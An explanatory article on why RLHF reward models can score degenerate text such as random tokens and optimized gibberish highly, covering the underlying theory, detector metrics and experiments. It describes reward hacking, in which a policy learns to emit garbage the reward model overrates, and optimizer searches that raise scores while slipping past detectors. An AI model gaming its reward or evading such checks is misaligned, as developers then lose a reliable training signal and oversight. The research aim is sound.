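# Why reward models can score garbage text highly, and whether detectors can catch it

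## Reward models, degenerate inputs and how detectors are scored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is meant to be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the *policy*, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to raise its scores. Developers use a reward model for this because human judges are too slow and expensive to read every response.

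Reward models sometimes give high scores to degenerate inputs, which are texts with no usable meaning as a response, such as random characters or an endlessly repeated phrase. An optimizer guided only by the score has nothing to steer it away from such text. This has led to interest in detectors, which are separate checks that flag inputs whose scores can't be trusted.

### From preference pairs to a score

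The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected such a set. NVIDIA took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and generated two responses to each with different models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The set has 40,476 samples.

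Human labels are expensive, so the largest sets rely on language models for most of the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, used human-verified examples to guide the automatic annotators, and trained on the 26 million pairs that remained after curation. Labels from both people and models are relative. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response doesn't have to be correct, only better than the one it is paired with.

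Developers build the reward model from an existing language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of internal values at each one. A small extra layer, the "head", turns the vector at the last token into a single number, written $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$.

The usual training method assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends on the difference between their scores:

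$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the implied probability of the human label is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$ and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, that probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which widens the gaps that agree with the labels and narrows or reverses the others.

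Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so training does not fix where zero lies. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, training also does not tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-token responses. The average score was about −30 for one model and about +17 for another. To interpret a score of +10 for garbage text, one therefore needs to know what score the same model gives a good answer to the same prompt.

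### What an optimizer does with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. Selection favours overrated responses as well as good ones, so the user gets a bad response if the reward model mistakenly scores it highest.

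Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model that training started from. The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The penalty grows as the policy makes its responses more likely than the reference model would, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

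With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become 100 times more likely than under the reference model receives a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 100 \approx 0.46$ points of reward. The penalty can be far larger for garbage. Suppose a policy learned to write, with near certainty, a string of 100 tokens that each had a one-in-10,000 chance under the reference model. The penalty would be about 92 points, whereas with $\beta = 0$ there would be none.

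Overoptimization, also known as reward hacking, means pushing a reward model's score past the point where real quality rises with it. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among its signs. Measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality. Researchers often use a gold reward, which commonly comes from a larger reward model, to check a smaller one. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) relabelled a preference set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. They counted an attack as successful when the small and large models ranked two responses in opposite orders. Outside this artificial setting, they used human judges or strong language models instead. A gold reward model is also learned and has its own blind spots, so a high gold score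 for plain nonsense would show a fault in the gold model.

### The training distribution and what lies outside it

Preference data consist overwhelmingly of fluent text. In the NVIDIA set, instruction-following models wrote every response, averaging about 1,700 characters. Annotators could also mark a sample "Neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues discarded any sample with even one such mark. The filter is sensible for teaching the difference between good and better answers, but it makes pairs in which both responses failed completely the most likely to be missing.

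Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). "Near" OOD text differs from it a little, such as an ordinary answer with a few wrong words, and "far" OOD text hardly resembles it. Degenerate inputs can be either. The table groups them by how they arise. The single tokens and the optimized string come from published experiments, and the other examples are made up.

| Kind | How it arises | Example |
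|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Draw each token from the vocabulary with equal probability | ocular }; ител Saskatch _cfg 刨 forty |
| Scrambled words | Insert, delete or replace words at random in a real response | "The council approved the new budget" becomes "The lantern approved new seventeen budget" |
| Single tokens | Submit one vocabulary entry as the whole response | .assertFalse |
| Repetition | Repeat a word or phrase, often after a normal opening | The answer is the answer is the answer is the answer is |
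| Optimized strings | Search for non-linguistic text that raises the score | jetzt晚南通 LoginPage jetzt LoginPage晚 |

Scrambling has the advantage that its severity can be adjusted. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed each word with a set probability and raised that probability in steps, moving responses from near to far OOD. They acknowledge that such text does not represent any real-world shift.

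A single-token response can be sensible or degenerate. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. "Love" is a good answer to that question, but most of the code fragments, stray punctuation and pieces of words are not.

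The optimized string in the table is part of a response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning against one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models to find it. Strings of this class can outscore good answers. The string looks much like random tokens to a human reader, but it has a different origin, and results for random tokens do not apply to it.

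### The only confidence a score offers

A standard reward model returns a score with no indication of how far to trust it. A score of +10 could be based on thousands of similar training examples or on none. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data and that more data would reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, starts from the fact that ordinary reward models do not account for it.

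What one can compute is a confidence about a pair. LeVine and colleagues treat the two responses as two classes, apply the softmax function that classifiers use, and take the larger value. For scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, with $r_1$ the higher, this is the Bradley-Terry probability again:

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

A score gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. If a nonsense string scores 12 and a good answer scores 6, the formula implies a 99.8% probability that a person would prefer the nonsense. The formula uses only the gap, so a gap caused by a large scoring error produces the same confidence as one based on solid evidence.

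In the scheme that *RewardUQ* adopts, an uncertainty-aware reward model outputs a score and an uncertainty estimate, which together define an interval around the score. If one response scores 2.0 ± 1 and another 0.5 ± 1, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5, and the first response's win probability anywhere from 38% to 97%. Whether the intervals widen on garbage text has to be tested experimentally.

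### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a number for each input. Here, a higher number means the input looks less like normal data. The detector can compute it from the reward model's scores or internal vectors, or from the text itself. It then flags inputs whose number is above a threshold and accepts the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more garbage but also flags more good responses, so researchers usually report two measures that do not depend on one hand-picked threshold.

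AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of one class that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of the other class, so lower values are better.

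Suppose a detector gives twenty normal responses the values 1 to 20, and five garbage responses the values 10.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a garbage response with a normal one. The garbage response at 10.5 ranks above 10 normal responses, the one at 18.5 above 18, the one at 19.5 above 19, and the last two above all 20. Garbage therefore ranks higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 87%. For FPR@95, a threshold of 19.2 accepts 19 of the 20 normal responses, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five garbage responses, those at 10.5 and 18.5, so FPR@95 is 40%.

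The same detector can thus do reasonably well on one measure while the other shows that it passes 40% of garbage responses. That might be tolerable in a filter for occasional bad inputs. It is a bigger problem during optimization, which favors high-scoring responses rather than sampling garbage at random. If the 40% that passes includes strings with very high scores, training will find them and make them more common.

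### Three levels of test

Experiments on reward models and detectors therefore differ in how hard researchers searched for a failure. The weakest level is the fixed test, which uses inputs chosen without reference to the reward model or the detector, such as scrambled words or random tokens. A fixed test can show how a reward model typically scores a given kind of garbage and how well a detector separates that kind from normal text, but, with one exception, it cannot rule out the existence of high-scoring garbage. Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token response, so their results are complete at that length for the prompts and models they tested. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are already more than 16 billion possible two-token responses.

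Under reward-only pressure, an optimizer raises the reward model's score, and the detector has no influence on the search. The attack by Zhang and colleagues applies only this pressure, with the score as its sole feedback and no KL penalty. Best-of-N sampling and ordinary RLHF apply it more mildly. A single success proves that high-scoring garbage exists and that a search can reach it, while a failure may only mean that the search was weak. Researchers can also run a detector on the optimizer's outputs. A good result is encouraging but limited, because the optimizer wasn't rewarded for avoiding the detector.

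The attack by Bukharin and colleagues trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores high and a second scores low. Disagreement between reward models is a common detector, so the attack searches for text that this detector would flag. It can show how bad such text is, but not how much high-scoring garbage the detector would miss.

Joint pressure is the most demanding level, where the optimizer raises the score while keeping the detector's output below its threshold. A deliberate attacker would do this, but developers also create this pressure when they subtract a detector's output from the reward during training, because the policy is then rewarded for text that scores high and gets a low detector output. Only tests at this level give direct evidence of whether a detector can serve as a safeguard inside training. A detector that passes has withstood only one optimizer with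 one budget, and a longer or cleverer search could still get past it.

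## Theory: why training does not fix the score of garbage text

The Bradley-Terry loss does not rule out high-scoring garbage text, because it constrains only the score gap between the two texts in each pair in a finite training set.

### What the loss leaves free

Call the two responses in the earlier worked example A, which scored 2.0, and B, which scored 0.5. Now consider a string of random tokens, G, that appears in no pair. The loss on A and B is about 0.20 whether G scores −50 or +50. The same holds for a whole data set. If $S$ is the set of prompt-response combinations that occur in training, then

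$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y)\ \text{ for all } (x,y)\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{L}(r') = \mathcal{L}(r),$$

whatever values $r'$ takes outside $S$. Held-out test pairs from the same source don't help, because G does not appear in them either.

Even inside $S$, adding any constant $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models by taking a median or a minimum. That makes no sense if each model has its own constants, so they added a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)$. For A and B, scores of 0.75 and −0.75 keep the gap of 1.5 and make this penalty zero. The penalty fixes the level of the trained responses' scores, but G still isn't part of the calculation.

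The Bradley-Terry model was originally a model of contests in which each player has a separate strength, and statisticians have worked out how many matches it takes to estimate those strengths. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that these results do not carry over directly to reward models, because one network scores every prompt and response. If each response had its own free parameter, a response outside the training data would have no score. A shared network scores it by extrapolating from the training pairs. This extrapolation lets a reward model judge a good answer it was never trained on, and it also produces G's score.

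### How the final layer extrapolates

The last step in computing a score is a weighted sum. Call the vector of internal values at the last token $h(x,y)$, its entries *features*, and the head's weights $w$. Then

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, h_i(x,y) = \|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. For a given head, an extreme score needs a long feature vector, a close alignment with $w$, or both.

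Here is a made-up reward model with two features and $w = (0.6, -0.8)$, which has length 1. The last column gives the change in score after one training step on the pair A and B, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Text | Features | Score | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | (3, 1) | 1.0 | +0.06 |
| B, rejected | (1, 2) | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| G, garbage | (10, −2) | 7.6 | +0.26 |

The model correctly ranks A above B, but G scores far higher than both because its features are unusually large and have a big component along $w$.

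The last column comes from a formula that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived for the effect of one gradient step on a response outside the pair. With learning rate $\eta$, the score of a response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\;\sigma\big(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)\big)\;\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big\rangle$$

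The step raises the score of any text whose features point the same way as the difference between the chosen and rejected features. In the example, that difference is (2, −1), and G gains more than four times as much as the answer the annotators preferred. The formula applies when training changes only the head. Training the whole network adds terms, but Razin and colleagues found that their conclusions from the formula also held in experiments that updated every weight.

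Extrapolation of this kind often works well. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on four hand-written responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. The models with a linear head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Features from a pretrained language model encode meaning, so a paraphrase has features close to those of the original. Garbage text has no such counterpart in the training data, so this result gives no reason to expect a sensible score for it.

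Some of the head's weights may not reflect human preferences at all. Developers start the head from small random values, and each gradient step moves $w$ along the difference $h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)$. If the features stay fixed and the training pairs never differ in some direction, $w$ keeps its random starting value in that direction. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the *effective rank* of feature vectors, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with 4,096 features, it was about 23 on the training data and 34 on a separate benchmark. Even fluent new text thus spreads into directions that the training data used little. Garbage could go further into these directions, where the weights may reflect their random starting values more than the annotators' preferences.

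Hong and colleagues mainly studied how Bradley-Terry training spreads the feature vectors out. The loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, from 0.20 at a gap of 1.5 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. They found that the head's length stays close to 1 throughout training, so the network widens the gaps by pushing the chosen and rejected vectors apart. The size of each update to the head depends on both how wrong the ranking is and how far apart the two vectors are. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies this effect of distance and proposes a normalization scheme called NormBT.

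Hong and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the growing spread in the vectors' lengths, so they penalize the squared sum of the scores in each training batch. They measured how well reward models agreed with a gold reward model using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. An ordinary reward model reached 0.705 on new prompts, but only 0.587 when the language models that wrote the responses were also absent from the training data. Reward models trained with the penalty agreed better with the gold model in every condition. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed. All the responses in the gold-model tests were answers from language models, so these tests do not show whether the penalty lowers the scores of garbage text.

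The evidence that feature-vector length causes the problem is weaker than the evidence that the remedy helps. In their 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model, the feature vectors had lengths between about 174 and 186, a 7% difference that changes a score by only 7% if the direction stays the same. A change in direction can change the score far more. During policy training, average rewards from this model ranged from about 1 to 3, and a score of 3 at length 180 means a cosine of only 0.017 between the feature vector and $w$. A text whose feature vector pointed along $w$ would score about 180.

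### Networks far from their training data

Theory gives a more worrying result for simpler networks, whose scores have no upper limit. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

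Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means the line can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ outscores the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the classifier's confidence in it approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every $x$ if no two classes have the same linear part in any region. The same argument applies to a ReLU network with a single output, such as a reward score. Along almost any line, the score goes to plus or minus infinity unless the slope in the final region is zero.

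In practice, the effect can appear with little scaling. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until ordinary classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, the median scaling factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the data set. They also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design whose units respond only near stored examples, become uncertain far from the data. Whether a classifier is confident far from the data therefore depends on its architecture.

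The theorem does not directly apply to language-model reward models. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Text is more restricted still, because each token selects one vector from a fixed table and that vector can't be scaled up. With a limited context length, there are finitely many possible inputs, so the score has a maximum. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, because attention is not linear within regions.

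They also normalize their internal vectors. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, which cancels a multiplication by $\alpha$ almost exactly. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer norm anywhere in a fully connected network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound for every input, however far from the data. It also shows that without one, some training sets lead to outputs of unlimited size. In the paper's experiments on one-dimensional curves, ordinary networks continued the local trend in a straight line beyond the data, while normalized ones soon levelled off.

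The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. The bound on their outputs depends on the largest target value in the training set, but Bradley-Terry training has no target values. It keeps widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some networks with layer normalization fit the training data perfectly and still allow unlimited outputs. The guarantee therefore also depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

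For a trained reward model, we can find a ceiling on the score more directly. Llama and Qwen models normalize the final vector just before the head, so its length can't exceed a fixed value, and no score can exceed that value times the length of $w$. In the Qwen example, the lengths that Hong and colleagues observed imply a ceiling of about 180 or somewhat higher. Normalization therefore prevents infinite scores but still allows scores about 60 times larger than those of normal responses.

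### Equal test accuracy, different scores elsewhere

If the training data don't determine a text's score, two training runs can score it differently. Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure *underspecified* when it reliably gives good results on held-out data from the training distribution but variable results on other data. To test reward models for this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

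On held-out summarization data, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so they would have looked interchangeable in an evaluation on such data. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model for best-of-N sampling. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several candidates may be about equally good. But each model also scored the other's winner clearly lower than the model that had picked it did. Reinforcement learning against one reward model lowered the agreement between models further, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

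The reward models disagreed about fluent summaries and chat replies that were close to the training data. Test accuracy did not determine how the models would score even this text, and it is an even weaker guide to how they would score random tokens. This disagreement makes ensembles attractive as detectors, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the members of an ensemble shared.

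### Low average error and a bad optimal policy

Test accuracy is also an average, and a rare error barely affects an average. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out when a low average error can still lead to a bad policy. They call a data distribution $D$ safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on $D$, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward has regret below a limit $L$. The error is the difference between the learned and true rewards, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Regret is the shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has 1.

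Their first result looks reassuring. If $D$ gives every possible response some probability, then it is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. The catch is how small. For one prompt and one choice of response, their general bound reduces to roughly

$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\,\min_{y} D(y)$$

If there are 128,000 possible one-token responses, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/128,000. The bound guarantees regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below about one part in 1.8 million. Each additional token makes this requirement at least 128,000 times stricter. Fluri and colleagues proved that their general bound cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

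In the negative result, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the responses it writes have a total probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$. The proof uses a reward model that is correct everywhere except on those responses, where it gives very high scores. The following made-up case has one prompt and three possible responses.

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
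|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker answer | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garbage | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, or 0.2% of the reward range. If each preference pair were two independent draws from these responses, only about one pair in 500 would compare the garbage with a real answer. The reward model would look excellent in testing, but the policy that maximizes it always writes garbage and has regret 1, the worst possible.

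A KL penalty changes the outcome by an amount that depends on its weight. The optimal policy under the penalty has a known form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model produces the three responses in the proportions shown in the table, the optimal policy writes garbage 1% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. This sudden change fits a result by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who proved that the harm from a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$.

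Fluri and colleagues extended their negative result to RLHF with Bradley-Terry preferences and a KL penalty. The result still holds if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to write. Language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses, so this condition is probably met often.

This theorem allows the bad reward model to assign arbitrarily high scores, but a real network's scores have an upper limit. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty for the unlikely 100-token string in the earlier KL example is about 92 points. In the Qwen example, the string would need a score of about 95 for the policy to benefit from writing it, which requires a cosine of more than 0.5 with $w$, compared with 0.017 for normal responses. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty falls to 9 points. A strong KL penalty therefore probably protects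 against very unlikely garbage better than the worst-case theorem suggests, but a weak one may give little protection.

Developers could also add garbage to the training pairs as rejected responses. Fluri and colleagues proved that no choice of data meets their standard when at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies write responses with none in common. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a hundred garbage strings are enough, because their shares of the data can't all exceed 1%. Billions of such strings exist, so if adding garbage helps, it must do so by changing how the network extrapolates to garbage strings that aren't in the data.

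### How common such text is

These are worst-case results. Under the definition that Fluri and colleagues use, a single bad reward model makes a data distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. They expect deep learning to do better than the worst case and leave open how many real failures their analysis explains.

Hein and colleagues measured how much a classifier's confidence on noise can differ between the typical case and the worst case. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. They also ran a search that changed each pixel slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible. The table gives the average confidence of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

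| Training method | Real test images | Noise | Noise after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Noise images added | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Searched noise images added | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

The ordinary classifier was less confident about plain noise than about real photographs, but the search found noise that it classified with near certainty. Adding plain noise to the training data solved the problem for plain noise but hardly helped against the search. Only training on noise found by such a search helped much. Reward models resemble the classifier in at least one respect, because they usually give random tokens low scores.

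A rough calculation for the Qwen example shows how high-scoring garbage can exist but be rare. The model has 2,048 features. Suppose, unrealistically, that each garbage string gave a feature vector of length 180 in a random direction. In a space that large, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$, so most scores would fall within 4 points of zero. About one string in a billion would score above 24. The model's vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens allows 23 billion two-token strings, so about 23 of them would score that high. Real feature vectors are far from random, so the true number could be zero or many thousands. In this example, random sampling would need about a billion attempts to find one such string. Only an attack experiment can measure how much faster a search guided by the score would be.

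## Tests on fixed garbage: random tokens, scrambled words and single tokens

Reward models usually give garbage low scores when nobody has searched for a string that fools them. They make more mistakes on text that is only slightly damaged. Some language models that act as judges accept an answer that consists of one punctuation mark.

### Scrambled and translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's reward model, built on DeBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards. The reward model's training data included pairs of summaries labeled with human preferences. They measured how often the model picked the summary that people preferred, first in English and then in machine translations into French, German and Spanish.

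They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the pairs into ten confidence bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of pairs. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half of the pairs and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 60% right. The gaps are 10 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 5%.

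| Text to summarize | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The rows with translated text are averages over the three languages. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's lead over guessing. Translating only the text to be summarized had a much smaller effect.

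Translation produces only one degree of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English text at rising rates. At a rate of 25%, one sentence included the phrase "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". At low rates, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. At high rates, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and the model became better calibrated than on clean text. The model's results on translated summaries were roughly like those on summaries with 15% of their words scrambled.

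Good calibration on heavily scrambled summaries does not show that the reward model gives garbage low scores. LeVine and colleagues scrambled both summaries in each pair. If the model scores two pieces of garbage about equally, whether high or low, its confidence is near 50%. Its accuracy should also be near 50%, because human labels mean little once both summaries are nonsense. Optimization depends on how the model scores garbage relative to a good answer, and this experiment did not compare the two. A detector based on the level of the scores worked better as scrambling increased, which is indirect evidence that the scores fell.

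Even completely random prompts lowered the model's accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, so the model must have judged the summaries largely without using the text they were meant to summarize. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a test of two newer process reward models, which score a solution step by step, on solutions paired with the wrong question. Skywork's model typically lowered its reward by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's mostly kept its reward high. A model that overlooks the prompt this way can reward a fluent answer to a different question.

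### Small edits to ordinary answers

The overconfidence near the training data fits the findings of *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which tested much milder changes. It applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs. The edits should not change which response is better. Some put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, and others mimic typing errors by replacing a letter in 30% of the words. Most edits changed both responses in the same way, so any loss of style affected both.

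The tests covered seven leading reward models that output a score, with 3 billion to almost 30 billion parameters, and three generative models, which read both responses and name the better one. All lost accuracy, and in many cases the more adversarial edits pushed it below 50%. One such edit adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

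The maths problems in RewardBench show how a reward model can rank solutions correctly for a poor reason. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case, because the model had been rewarding the box. Other edits changed the scores drastically without changing the ranking, and those score changes could still disturb a policy that learns from them.

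Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. Their data had a human score $s$ for each response, so they could use a squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. With $\tilde y$ as a machine-written paraphrase of $y$, they minimized

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

With $\alpha=10$, accuracy on edited chat pairs rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on the original pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Accuracy also rose on kinds of edit that were absent from the training data. On edited coding and maths pairs, it rose only from 65.9% to 69.1%, far below the same model's 84.9% on the originals.

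Rewording affects some newer models less. In *Reward Under Attack*, rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved the rewards of both process reward models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. These were maths models, so the result may not carry over to models that score chat. The edited text in both studies remained readable, so the failures were misrankings of real answers rather than high scores for nonsense.

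### Every one-token response

Single tokens are a harsher test, because most of them make no sense as an answer. Christian and colleagues found that each of their ten reward models gave most tokens low scores and a small number much higher ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama, the average token scored −6.8 as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" prompt. The highest-scoring token, "freedom", scored 3.4, more than six standard deviations above the average. A 2-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Gemma, gave its highest score, 4.6, to "LOVE".

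The two models differed more in their lowest-scoring tokens. The Llama model's lowest was the code fragment ".assertFalse", at −11.4. The word "homosexuals" was second lowest, and most of the tokens just above it were pieces of code or rows of symbols. The Gemma model's lowest 22 tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, but they also included "pathologist". Every code fragment, whitespace token and control token in its vocabulary therefore scored at least as high as "pathologist".

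Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's training put more weight on harmlessness and the Llama model's more on helpfulness. Code fragments do not always score very low. The Llama model gave ".life" a score of 3.0, higher than the 2.3 it gave "love". The word inside the fragment apparently affected the score much more than the stray dot did.

Neither model's list of top tokens contains whitespace or control tokens. This is reassuring for one-token answers to this prompt, but the models differ enough that it's hard to generalize. Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The average Kendall's τ between two models was 0.55, which means that two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average. If they disagree this much about real concepts, one model's low score for an odd string is weak evidence of how the others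 would score it.

Reward models also tended to overvalue common words. Christian and colleagues compared each word's score with its frequency in English, using three prompts that asked for the greatest, best or worst thing ever. Depending on the prompt, common words scored significantly higher in seven to ten of the ten models. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After they adjusted for sentiment, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

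Word frequency should have little to do with the quality of an answer, and Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the pretrained language model on which a reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports a role for this base model. It reports systematic differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, found by running the same exhaustive search on more reward models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

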